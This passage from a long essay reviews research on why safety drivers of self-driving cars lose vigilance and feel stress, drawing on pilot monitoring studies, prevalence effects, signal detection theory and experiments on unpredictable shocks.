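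The drivers rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding, yet the wave was smaller. An easier main task often makes the wave larger, because it leaves people with more attention for the tones. The N1, an earlier wave that reflects simple perception, did not change. The drivers seem to have heard the tones equally well but processed their meaning less fully.

This fits shrinking attention, but Solís-Marcos and colleagues accept that drivers may instead have made less effort, because people who find a job easy may try less hard at everything. A resource theorist could also argue that supervising the automation may have taken up attention that steering would not, because the researchers had told drivers it was not fully reliable. The lower ratings of mental demand count against that explanation, unless drivers are poor judges of how hard they are watching, as the Texas Tech results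 hinted.

The smaller wave may not matter in practice, because drivers responded correctly to over 98% of the tones in every condition. The wave also shrank steadily over the six drives, so fatigue probably added to any effect of the automation.

### Pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts

The strongest evidence on mind-wandering comes from airline cockpits, where one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot has to speak up as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, watched 16 Boeing 747 pilots do this in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

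The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter, and only one pilot made every callout. In nine of the misses, the pilot was only busy with another duty, such as talking to air traffic control. In another eight, the pilot only reported, when next asked, thinking about something unrelated to the flight. Six misses involved both, and the remaining 12 involved neither. Other duties had the most obvious effect, since pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring but 42% when they were also doing something else.

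Casner and Schooler attributed no misses to depletion, because performance did not decline over a flight segment. This is weak evidence against the resource account, because depletion had little chance to appear. The segments averaged 16.5 minutes and had about three callouts each, and the pilots' other duties kept interrupting the watch. But the results don't fit a gradual build-up of boredom either, because the pilots' minds wandered from the start of a segment and did not wander more as it went on.

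The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 43% of the time when they had no other duty, compared with 10% when they were handling the aircraft's systems or talking. This supports the underload account. But with the most advanced automation on, the monitoring pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time and the flying pilots only 21%, even though both were mostly watching a computer fly the aircraft and spent similar amounts of time on other tasks. Feeling responsible for the flight may keep the mind on it, even when there is little to do. If so, the mind of a safety driver working alone may wander less than the monitoring pilots' did, because nobody else is in charge of the car.

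Many pilots seem to have chosen when to let their minds wander. During the approach to the airport, they had gaps between altitude instructions, and 32 of their 38 off-task thoughts came in those gaps. Pilots who reported off-task thoughts in this phase had made 92% of the preceding callouts. During the earlier arrival phase, which had no such gaps, pilots who reported off-task thoughts had made 68% of them, compared with 91% for pilots who were thinking about the flight. A back-up driver doesn't know when a takeover will come, and so cannot choose a safe time to daydream.

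*Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) describes an earlier experiment, which suggests that automation does not necessarily make people think about unrelated things. Casner and Schooler asked 18 pilots about their thoughts during a simulated descent into New York. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task (27% of the time, down from 50%) and more about the rest of the flight (56%, up from 29%). Unrelated thoughts hardly changed. They depended more on the pilot's performance, at 21% when the pilot was meeting the required altitudes and speeds and 7% when the pilot was missing them. As a self-driving car improves, more of the drive goes well, and the driver has no route to plan with the spare attention.

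Casner and Schooler concluded that people who monitor have few ways to succeed, because constant watching wears down their attention, other duties distract them, and a mental break may come at the wrong moment. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary on the main theories of attention, argues more generally that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans.

### Boredom, distress and the limits of both accounts

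If underload is the main problem, a back-up driver's stress consists mostly of boredom and the effort of staying awake, with little alarm. Bored people want to be engaged in something interesting and aren't, so they can be miserable without feeling threatened. Saxby's first study partly supports this view. Students in the automated car found the drive less challenging than the control group did, but no more threatening or uncontrollable.

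Underload is worst at explaining another result of the same study, which is that distress rose in every group, including the students who had almost nothing to do. Across the whole sample it rose by 0.93 standard deviations, more than engagement fell. It rose most in the wind, as the overload account predicts, but it rose as much in the automated car as it did in normal driving. In the second study it rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Scanlon and colleagues found the same rise in distress after the automated hour as after the manual one, although the drivers had rated the automated hour as less work.

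The automated drivers should have been the most distressed if the distress came from having too little to do, and the least distressed if it came from having too much. A supporter of the underload account could reply that the two groups were distressed for different reasons, and that boredom also counts as distress on these questionnaires, but a single distress score can't confirm this. Some of the rise may also have had little to do with driving. Saxby's students started with less distress than is usual on this questionnaire, and the researchers suggest that they were looking forward to the simulator. A dull session without phones or watches would have disappointed them whatever their task.

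The overload account explains performance less well. One problem is the students who were slow to react to the van. Another is an earlier simulator study by Matthews and Desmond, in which tired drivers steered worse on straight stretches but not on bends, where they had more to do. If their attention had run out, they should have had more trouble on the bends. Chong and Baldwin also question the idea that vigilance uses up a fuel in the brain. The brain's total energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working or resting, and local blood flow changes by about 5% at most during a task. They prefer to explain active fatigue by the build-up of strengthened connections between nerve cells. This weakens the claim that attention draws on a literal store of energy, though attention could still be limited in some other way.

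Underload seems the better explanation of drowsiness and slow reactions on long, quiet drives. It is a weaker explanation for distress, and for busy roads like the one in the Texas Tech study.

### An experiment to separate them

A fair test would independently vary how much drivers have to inspect and how much they have to do with their hands. Two groups would supervise an automated car, one on a quiet road and one on a busy road, and two more would steer along the same roads. If overload is the main cause of lapses in vigilance, vigilance should fall faster on the busy road, and steering should not help. If underload is the main cause, steering should help, especially on the quiet road. A fifth group would ride along with no duty to watch, as a baseline for distress.

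The closest experiments each did part of this. Greenlee and colleagues varied the number of cars in one study and compared manual with automated driving in another. Saxby and colleagues varied how much people did by hand, but gave the automated group no road hazards to look for until the automation was off. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) relied on questionnaires, which cannot separate the effort of watching from the effort of staying awake.

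The full experiment would also be expensive if its failures were as rare as real ones, because each person could supply only one good measurement. Saxby and colleagues needed 168 students to measure responses to a single van after drives of half an hour or less. Five groups on watches of several hours would probably take hundreds of people, and nothing would happen during most of the time the researchers paid for.

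## The view that attention falls because takeovers are rare

A driver who is neither worn out nor drowsy may still stop checking a car that almost never goes wrong. After hundreds of uneventful hours, the driver can reasonably expect the next hour to be uneventful too. The driver may then look at the road less often, or look as often but want stronger evidence of danger before taking the wheel. Either habit is harmless on most days, but it makes the driver more likely to miss the failure that eventually comes.

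Overload and underload develop during a drive, so a break should help with both. An expectation learned over months would outlast a break or a night's sleep. If expectation is the main problem, even a rested driver at the start of a shift will miss some failures, and will miss a larger share as the software improves. Stress should fall at the same time, because a driver who has stopped expecting failures has less to worry about.

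### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates self-driving cars. It is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls handled normal running and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. Designers who thought people unreliable automated every task they could and left operators with the rest, including noticing when the automation had failed.

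Bainbridge gave two reasons why operators would do this badly. The first was the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. (This claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since the watchers still caught most of the double jumps in the second hour.) The second was experience. Bainbridge argued, from observation rather than experiment, that operators do not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

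The obvious remedies still depend on someone paying attention. An alarm can detect faults, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can probably rest a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a car fails silently, its earlier good performance gives the driver no reason to suspect a problem.

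An operator who notices a failure must still be able to take control. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at manual control. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn how it was behaving, whereas a back-up driver may have a few seconds. Takeovers also tend to come when conditions are abnormal and the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Back-up drivers are somewhat better off than these operators because they still drive by hand some of the time.

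Bainbridge did not expect operators of reliable systems to be relaxed. Bainbridge thought a "very boring but very responsible" job was among the worst kinds if it gave people no chance to keep up the skills they might need. At one automated plant, managers had to be there on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge also cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health. These were only correlations, and findings from a chemical plant may not apply to cars. But they suggest a complication for the prediction that stress falls as takeovers become rarer, because a driver might stop expecting a failure on any given day and still doubt their ability to handle one.

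### Steady automation in a flight simulator

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

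For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the alternating group.

This is weaker evidence about rarity than it may seem, because the important comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and one steady version of the automation failed often. People may settle into a routine with any system that behaves consistently, even a mediocre one. If so, a back-up driver might check less carefully in a car that fails at a steady rate, whatever that rate is. Software updates might then help by disrupting the routine, though they come much less often than every ten minutes.

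Participants also had to be busy for the effect to appear. When watching the systems was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. This suggests that busy participants had been moving their attention to the steering and fuel, which needed it more. An owner who supervises a car while answering messages is in a similar position to the busy participants. A safety driver who only watches is closer to the participants who performed well, though those participants met failures far more often than a safety driver does.

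Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to the safety driver's situation by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Participants who also had other flight tasks often missed the failure, and they missed it more often in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. By the time of a late failure, the automation had worked well for longer, so participants may have come to trust it. But they had also been watching for longer, and the ordinary vigilance decrement would produce the same result. With only one failure per person, it is hard to separate these explanations.

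Studies of cars have a similar difficulty. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people travelled about six kilometres with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. George Nasser, who led the study, attributes this to growing trust and reduced monitoring. But six kilometres takes only a few minutes to drive, which leaves little time to learn that a car is reliable. Participants may have already trusted automation before the study, or may have reacted late because they were not steering. Tran and Nayak (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars and Driver Alertness*, reviewed the evidence that over-reliance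 causes poor alertness and judged it inconclusive.

### The prevalence effect

Research on visual search tests the effect of rarity more directly, because the experimenter can change how often a target appears while keeping everything else the same. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

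The effect is much larger when targets are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Other illegal items turned up more often, so the players who missed the rarest ones had not simply stopped looking. Likewise, a safety driver could be good at catching a car's familiar faults and still miss a new one.

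The effect also appears among experts doing serious work, where misses have consequences that they don't have in a phone game. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic (figures from *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). The radiologists may have taken extra care in the test session, which could explain some of the gap, but the result is still strong evidence that training and high stakes do not remove the effect.

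Rarity seems to change how people search in two ways. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people looking for rare targets demanded more evidence before reporting one and gave up sooner on displays that seemed empty. Only giving up sooner is a loss of attention in the everyday sense. A driver who looks away too soon never sees the hazard, while one who demands more evidence may be looking straight at it and decide that the car will probably cope. A camera pointed at the driver's eyes could catch only the driver who looks away.

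### Rare hazards on the road

Drivers are also slower to notice rare things. In a simulator experiment in *Safety in numbers* (2014), people had to report every bus and motorcycle they saw, and they took longer to detect whichever was rare on their route.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, went on to test hazards in general. Licensed drivers watched third-of-a-second clips from real dashboard cameras, which ended just before the filming driver reacted. After each clip, they pressed a key to report whether a hazard needed an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal in the road, and learned whether they were right. Half of the clips contained a hazard on one day, and only 4% did on another.

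The 16 participants in the first experiment missed 18% of hazards when hazards were common and 40% when they were rare. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Unlike the Texas Tech drivers, they could tell hazardous scenes from safe ones about equally well in both conditions, so they missed more hazards because they were more reluctant to report them.

Kosovicheva and colleagues then tested two ways to reduce the effect. Some researchers had suspected that people press the usual key out of habit and realise their mistake too late. Letting participants correct each answer made little difference. They still missed 34% of rare hazards and 18% of common ones. In another experiment, the researchers told half of the participants about the effect and urged them to look out for rare hazards, but this did not help significantly. Across both groups, participants missed 37% of hazards when 10%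 of clips had one, and 57% when only 1% did. The 57% is a rough estimate because it comes from 32 people who saw five hazards each.

The effect largely disappeared when participants got no feedback after each clip on whether they were right. They then missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This matters for back-up drivers because their feedback is lopsided. A driver who lets the car carry on usually sees it cope and learns that waiting was fine, while one who takes over rarely finds out whether the car would have coped. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that ordinary drivers give themselves feedback by noticing that they did not need to brake, and that many such false alarms could make them slower to respond to a real hazard. A company that complains about needless takeovers would add to that feedback.

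In some experiments without feedback, rarity has had the opposite effect. People sorting coloured dots into blue and purple called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue ones became rare, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. A driver whose car seldom does anything wrong might similarly begin to treat small oddities as faults. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, looked for this in the dashboard-camera data and did not find it. Their more sensitive analysis instead found a small prevalence effect even without feedback.

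A moose in the road might grab attention however rarely one appears, so Song and Wolfe also tested whether rarity affected detection of the most dangerous hazards, using danger ratings that 48 other drivers had given to the clips. In the first experiment, participants missed far fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but their miss rate for these hazards still at least doubled when hazards were rare. The increase was 12 percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of hazards and 32 for the least dangerous quarter. When participants could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter shrank to 6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero, so some of the misses in the first experiment were probably slips of the finger. A similar slip in a car, such as pressing the wrong pedal, could be just as harmful as not seeing the hazard.

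People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rare. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants took 0.28 seconds to respond when every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds in the most similar condition of a second experiment, where half of the trials did. Much of the difference was probably time spent checking whether there was a hazard, which participants didn't need to do when every trial had one.

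None of these people was supervising a self-driving car. A back-up driver sees as many braking cars and wandering pedestrians as other drivers do, but the automation deals with nearly all of them. The rare event is a hazard that the car fails to handle. The driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's lack of response, and learns from experience that a hazard alone is no reason to act.

### How an ideal observer would respond

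Sensible decisions can lead people to miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. Signal detection theory explains why by describing what a perfectly rational observer would do with imperfect evidence.

Suppose the driver rates each moment on a single scale of how dangerous it looks. Safe moments average 0 and hazardous ones average 2, and the ratings for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The driver's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here d′ = 2. Because the curves overlap, some safe moments look more dangerous than some hazardous ones, and no rule for when to take over can catch every hazard without also causing needless takeovers.

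For any impression, the observer can ask how many times likelier it would be at a hazardous moment than at a safe one. This number is the likelihood ratio. The ideal observer takes over whenever it exceeds a threshold, β:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a needless takeover / cost of a miss]

Here p is the share of moments that are hazardous. The first bracket gives the odds against a hazard before the driver looks. If one moment in ten is hazardous, those odds are nine to one, so the evidence has to be nine times as likely with a hazard as without one to make the chances even. The second bracket adjusts for the stakes. If a miss is much worse than a needless takeover, the driver should act on weaker evidence. The rule follows from having the driver take over whenever waiting would do more harm on average.

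For these bell curves, β corresponds to the point d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ on the scale of impressions, where ln is the natural logarithm. The share of the hazard curve above that point is the detection rate, and the share of the no-hazard curve above it is the rate of needless takeovers.

| Share of moments that are hazardous (p) | Cost of a miss, in needless takeovers | β | Point on the scale | Hazards detected | Safe moments that prompt a takeover |
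|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 999 | 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

When half of all moments are hazardous (p = 0.5) and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the observer acts on any impression above 1, halfway between the averages for safe and hazardous moments, and catches 84% of hazards. As hazards become rarer, the observer catches a smaller share of them, even with the same eyesight, effort and alertness. At p = 0.1, the threshold rises just past the average for hazardous moments, so the observer misses more than half of them. At p = 0.001, even a very alarming impression is probably a false alarm, and the observer catches under 1% of hazards.

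Treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover almost exactly cancels the 999-to-one odds against a hazard, and detection returns to 84%. But the observer now takes over in about 16% of safe moments. Over 1,000 moments, that is roughly 159 needless takeovers and, on average, less than one hazard caught.

Participants in the dashboard-camera experiments missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, as an ideal observer would, but the increase was smaller. An ideal observer who had the participants' sensitivity and treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have missed about 12% of hazards when half of the clips contained one, and about 50% when 4% did. The participants missed 18% and 40%. Their extra misses at low prevalence are therefore poor evidence that they had stopped trying.

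### What the model leaves out

The result depends on how long a moment is. The driver of the partially automated vehicle mentioned earlier had to take over once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once in 900 to 1,500 ten-second moments, so p = 0.001 is about right if the driver makes one decision every ten seconds. In the last row of the table, the driver would then take over needlessly almost once a minute. Back-up drivers do not take over that often, and their passengers would not tolerate it.

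A real driver can usually do better than d′ = 2 because there is time for a second look. With d′ = 4, the ideal observer detects 61% of hazards at p = 0.001 even when a miss and a needless takeover are treated as equally bad. If a miss is treated as 1,000 times worse, detection rises to 98%, with needless takeovers in about 2% of safe moments. Making a failure easier to recognise, or visible for longer, therefore reduces the effect of rarity on detection. The model treats each moment as a single decision, but a driver can also lift off the accelerator, watch for another second and then brake, which helps only when the failure leaves enough time.

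It is also hard to say how much worse one error is than the other. Killing a pedestrian is surely more than 1,000 times worse than braking for no reason. If it is a million times worse, and d′ is still 2, the ideal observer takes over in 99% of safe moments, which amounts to driving by hand. But a needless takeover can also cause a crash, for example if the driver brakes hard in front of a lorry. The driver may also weigh the errors differently from the public. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found, according to its subtitle, that reward diminishes the prevalence effect, as the formula predicts if people care more about finding the rewarded targets. Just telling people that rare hazards matter had little effect in the dashboard-camera experiment. One of the prevalence effect's researchers writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that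 people have surprisingly little voluntary control over it.

Unlike an ideal observer, who knows p, a driver has to estimate it. People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, even when they can state the odds correctly, according to EARTH Magazine's *Our flawed perceptions of risk*. People who only read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Those who have both usually rely on experience. A safety driver fresh from training may therefore be too ready to intervene, and a year later not ready enough, even if the car hasn't changed. The model also doesn't account for whether the risk is spread evenly over time or whether the driver can tell when the danger is higher. The timing of takeovers can make a difference even if their number stays the same.

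Most importantly, the model assumes that the driver is looking at the road. It describes how to respond to an impression of the road but not how often to look.

### The dispute over complacency

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent. People who monitor several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than was optimal.

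Suppose a driver has good reason to look at a dashboard display once every five seconds and watch the road the rest of the time. A warning that shows for two seconds will come and go between glances 60% of the time. A driver who misses it may have done everything right, because looking at the display more often would have meant missing more on the road.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. The aviation safety site SKYbrary describes a related criticism, that complacency is a "folk model" which replaces one big term, such as human error, with another and explains nothing. This criticism is fair to accident reports that use the word as a finding, but less fair to researchers who define complacency as a shortfall in checking, because they can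 measure how often a person looks.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigned a penalty to each strategy and found the one with the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that task more reliable automation did not justify checking less. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy, but they became more efficient over time. If they had been learning to trust the automation too much, they should have become less efficient, so the result does not fit complacency well. They may just have needed practice at dividing their attention.

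For back-up drivers, the strength of the objection depends on what they were doing when they missed the failure. A safety driver who was checking a mirror when the car made an error about a cyclist ahead may have been checking as well as anyone could. The objection is weaker for the Google employees who used their devices for long stretches. Drivers need to look at the road often when the car can fail within seconds and without warning, and no plausible estimate of the effort and risk involved would justify looking elsewhere for minutes. The hardest case to judge is a driver who was watching the road and still reacted late. Records of eye movements would show that the driver had looked, but not whether he or she failed to recognise the danger or saw it and waited for the car to respond, as it had every time before.

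## The view that not knowing when is the source of stress

The safety-signal account holds that people under threat can relax only when something signals that the danger is absent. Nothing in a self-driving car indicates that the next minute will be safe, which gives a reason to doubt that even drivers who have stopped expecting failures are calm. Better software makes takeovers rarer, but drivers still can't tell when they won't be needed, so they stay on edge. On this view, most of the stress comes from waiting, and a driver could be strained after a shift in which nothing happened.

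### When silence means safety

The idea comes from experiments in which animals received electric shocks. Seligman and Binik (1977) argued in *Safety Signal Hypothesis* that an animal that always gets a signal before a shock will be afraid only during the signal, because the absence of the signal means safety. If the shocks come without a signal, the animal has no signal of safety and is afraid all the time.

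Two rival hypotheses also explain why animals prefer signalled shocks. One is that a warning lets the animal brace itself, which makes the shock less unpleasant. The other is that animals want to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. Since all three hypotheses predict this preference, Seligman and Binik looked instead at when the animals were afraid. Researchers had measured this fear by how much the animals cut back on licking or on pressing a bar for food.

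For a back-up driver, the hypotheses differ on how a takeover request helps. If the benefit comes from being able to brace, the request helps in the few seconds around the takeover. If it comes from knowing when one is safe, the driver benefits during all the hours when no request comes, but only if the car never fails without one. Suppose a car fails once in 40 hours on average and gives warning of four failures in five. Failures without warning then come once in 200 hours on average, which is a big improvement, but the driver still can't assume the car is safe whenever there is no request. Similarly, in the air traffic experiment described earlier, only observers with perfectly reliable cues kept up their detection rate to the end.

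*The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses* summarises the best-known animal evidence, an experiment by Weiss. Rats that had no control over the shocks they received had raised stress hormones and developed stomach lesions. Rats that saw a warning light before each shock, and rats that could prevent a shock by turning a wheel, showed about as little stress as rats that received no shocks.

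The rats with the wheel complicate the comparison with driving, because a back-up driver can also prevent harm, by braking in time. A driver who feels sure of catching any failure may not need safe periods to stay calm, but one who doubts there would be time to react has much less protection from stress. Confidence could also fade over the years if, as Bainbridge argued, people who mostly monitor lose the skills needed to take over.

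### Shocks and blasts of air

Experiments on people have given less consistent results. In one of the clearer ones, reported in *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, Grillon, Baas and colleagues (2004) threatened 36 volunteers with a shock to the wrist, set at a level each person found "highly annoying but not painful", and another 36 with a blast of air to the throat. In some two-minute periods, participants read on a screen that nothing would happen. In others, they read that a shock or blast could come only while a coloured shape was showing, or that one could come at any time. Both kinds of threatening period contained the same number of shocks or blasts, two, but differed in how much warning participants had.

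The researchers measured anxiety by playing sudden bursts of noise and recording how hard people blinked, because anxious people startle more strongly. When no shape was showing, people in the shock group blinked hardest if a shock could come at any time, less hard if a shape would warn them, and least if no shock was possible. Their own ratings of anxiety followed the same pattern.

Taking away the warning made no difference in the airblast group. These participants had rated the blast 1.8 out of 5 for unpleasantness, compared with 2.8 for the shock, and Grillon and colleagues concluded that unpredictability causes lasting anxiety only when the event is bad enough. Many takeovers, such as stepping in because the car is slow to change lanes, are probably more like the airblast. If so, a driver's anxiety should depend on how often near-collisions happen without warning, and hardly at all on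 the total number of takeovers.

Even with warnings, people in both the shock and airblast groups startled more during the supposedly safe gaps between shapes than in periods with no threat. Only the startle measure distinguished warned from unwarned threat. Heart rate and skin conductance, which driving researchers also use, did not show that unpredictable shocks were worse. A driving study that relied on those measures could therefore miss this kind of stress.

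Grillon and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings were mixed. A 1979 review concluded that predictable danger caused more arousal than unpredictable danger, and later studies using loud noises, disturbing pictures or air rich in carbon dioxide found no difference. Grillon and colleagues suggest that the events in some of these studies were too mild, or the measures too crude. This explanation may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a researcher can dismiss almost any negative result by calling the event too mild.

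*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) found stronger bodily stress responses to an uncertain drop than to a standard stress test that combines cold water with being watched. But the drop differs from the cold-water test in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the response was due to uncertainty.

### The arithmetic of random waiting

Suppose takeovers come at random, on average once in 40 driving hours. "At random" here means that the chance of a takeover in the next minute is the same however long the driver has already waited. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then

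e^(−t/40)

The probability of no takeover is about 99.96% for a single minute. For a six-hour shift it is e^(−0.15), or about 86%, so roughly six shifts in seven have no takeover.

A driver who had a takeover ten minutes ago and a driver who has gone 100 hours without one have the same 0.04% chance of a takeover in the next minute, and both can expect to wait another 40 hours on average. Half of all waits end within 28 hours, but about 8% last longer than 100. So neither a recent takeover nor a long quiet spell is a reason to relax or concentrate harder over the next few minutes.

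If a car needed its driver exactly once every 40 hours, rather than at random times averaging 40 hours apart, the driver could rest for the first 39 hours and get ready during the last, although the number of takeovers would be the same. Even a loose schedule would help. If the wait were equally likely to be any length up to 80 hours, the average would still be 40, but the driver would have good reason to be calmer early on, because the chance of a takeover in the next minute would rise from 0.02% at the start to 0.04% after 40 hours and 1.7% after 79.

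Real takeovers are spread less evenly. Suppose that junctions and roadworks take up 10% of driving time but account for 90% of takeovers. The chance of a takeover per minute is then about 0.4% in those places and 0.005% everywhere else, and a driver who knew this could relax a good deal on the open road. But someone who spends 30 hours a week at the wheel has only about three takeovers a month to learn this from, and a software update may change where they happen.

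The driver doesn't know the average rate either. Suppose a new version of the software fails on average either once in 40 hours or once in 400, and the driver starts out thinking these equally likely. After 40 hours without a takeover, the lower rate is about two and a half times as likely as the higher one, and the driver's estimate of the risk should have fallen by about a third. A long quiet spell is therefore a fair reason to worry somewhat less in general, but the driver still doesn't know which minutes are safe.

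### How briefly people can be fully ready

Because a takeover could come at any minute, a back-up driver would have to be ready the whole time, and psychologists have long known that people can't do this. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, wrote that we are by no means capable of "tensing our attention evenly at all times". *What is prepared in temporal preparation?* (Bausenhart and Ulrich, 2026) quotes this remark in its review of later research and reports that people can't sustain for long the effort needed to reach and hold the best state of readiness.

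In the typical experiment, a participant gets a warning signal, waits, and then responds as fast as possible to a target. When the wait is the same every time, people respond more slowly after longer waits, because they can't judge exactly when a long interval will end. According to *Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation*, responses are fastest when the wait is about 0.3 seconds and get slower as it grows, with the slowing levelling off towards 20 seconds.

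When the wait varies and every length is equally common, people respond faster after longer waits. The longer they have waited, the more likely the target is to appear soon, as with the takeovers spread over 80 hours. Researchers can remove this clue by making short waits more common than long ones, in a proportion that keeps the chance of a target constant throughout the wait. This is a laboratory version of random takeovers, and in it the benefit of a longer wait shrinks or disappears. *Change of Variable-Foreperiod Effects within an Experiment* (2022) used waits of this kind and found that fatigue had a larger effect when the wait was long.

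A back-up driver therefore has to settle for partial readiness and become more alert when something looks risky, such as a cyclist near a junction. This seems a sensible way to spread the effort, but it leaves the driver least prepared for a failure on a stretch that looks easy.

However, these experiments use waits of seconds and measure reaction speed rather than stress. They show that a driver can't stay fully ready for a whole stint, but not whether drivers find it distressing to know this and keep trying.

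### Rocks, snakes and shocks

The most precise evidence that uncertainty causes stress comes from *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016). In each of 320 rounds of a game, lasting about five and a half seconds each, 45 participants saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they received a painful shock to the hand, whatever they had guessed. A correct guess earned five pence.

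The odds changed every 26 to 38 rounds without notice. In some stretches, one rock hid a snake 90% of the time and the other rock did 10% of the time. In others, the odds were 70% and 30%, or 50% for both. Participants rated their stress 65 times during the game, and the researchers recorded skin conductance and pupil size for some of them.

The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate what that person believed about the odds. They then compared four possible explanations of the stress ratings: how surprised the person had recently been, uncertainty about the outcome of the current round, uncertainty about the current odds, and uncertainty about how quickly the odds were changing. Uncertainty about the current round's outcome predicted the ratings best, even after allowing for the number of recent shocks. It was highest when people thought the chance of a shock was 50%. Pupil size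 and skin conductance followed the same pattern.

People were more stressed by a shock that might come than by one that almost certainly would. These ratings fit both the view that uncertainty itself is stressful and the safety-signal hypothesis. The safety-signal hypothesis predicts the most fear when a shock is nearly certain, but whenever one rock was 90% dangerous, the other was 90% safe. Participants therefore had moments to relax during the predictable stretches that they didn't have during the 50% stretches.

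Stress may also have been useful. People whose stress ratings followed the uncertainty more closely guessed better, and the link was stronger for pupil size. A driver who felt tense only at risky moments might do better than one who was always tense or always calm. But the participants had hundreds of outcomes to learn from, far more than a driver gets from rare takeovers.

### Should great rarity calm the driver?

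The shock experiment is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to explain stress about very rare events. De Berker and colleagues measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a shock. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.001. Another common measure, entropy, leads to a similar conclusion. It expresses uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

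H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

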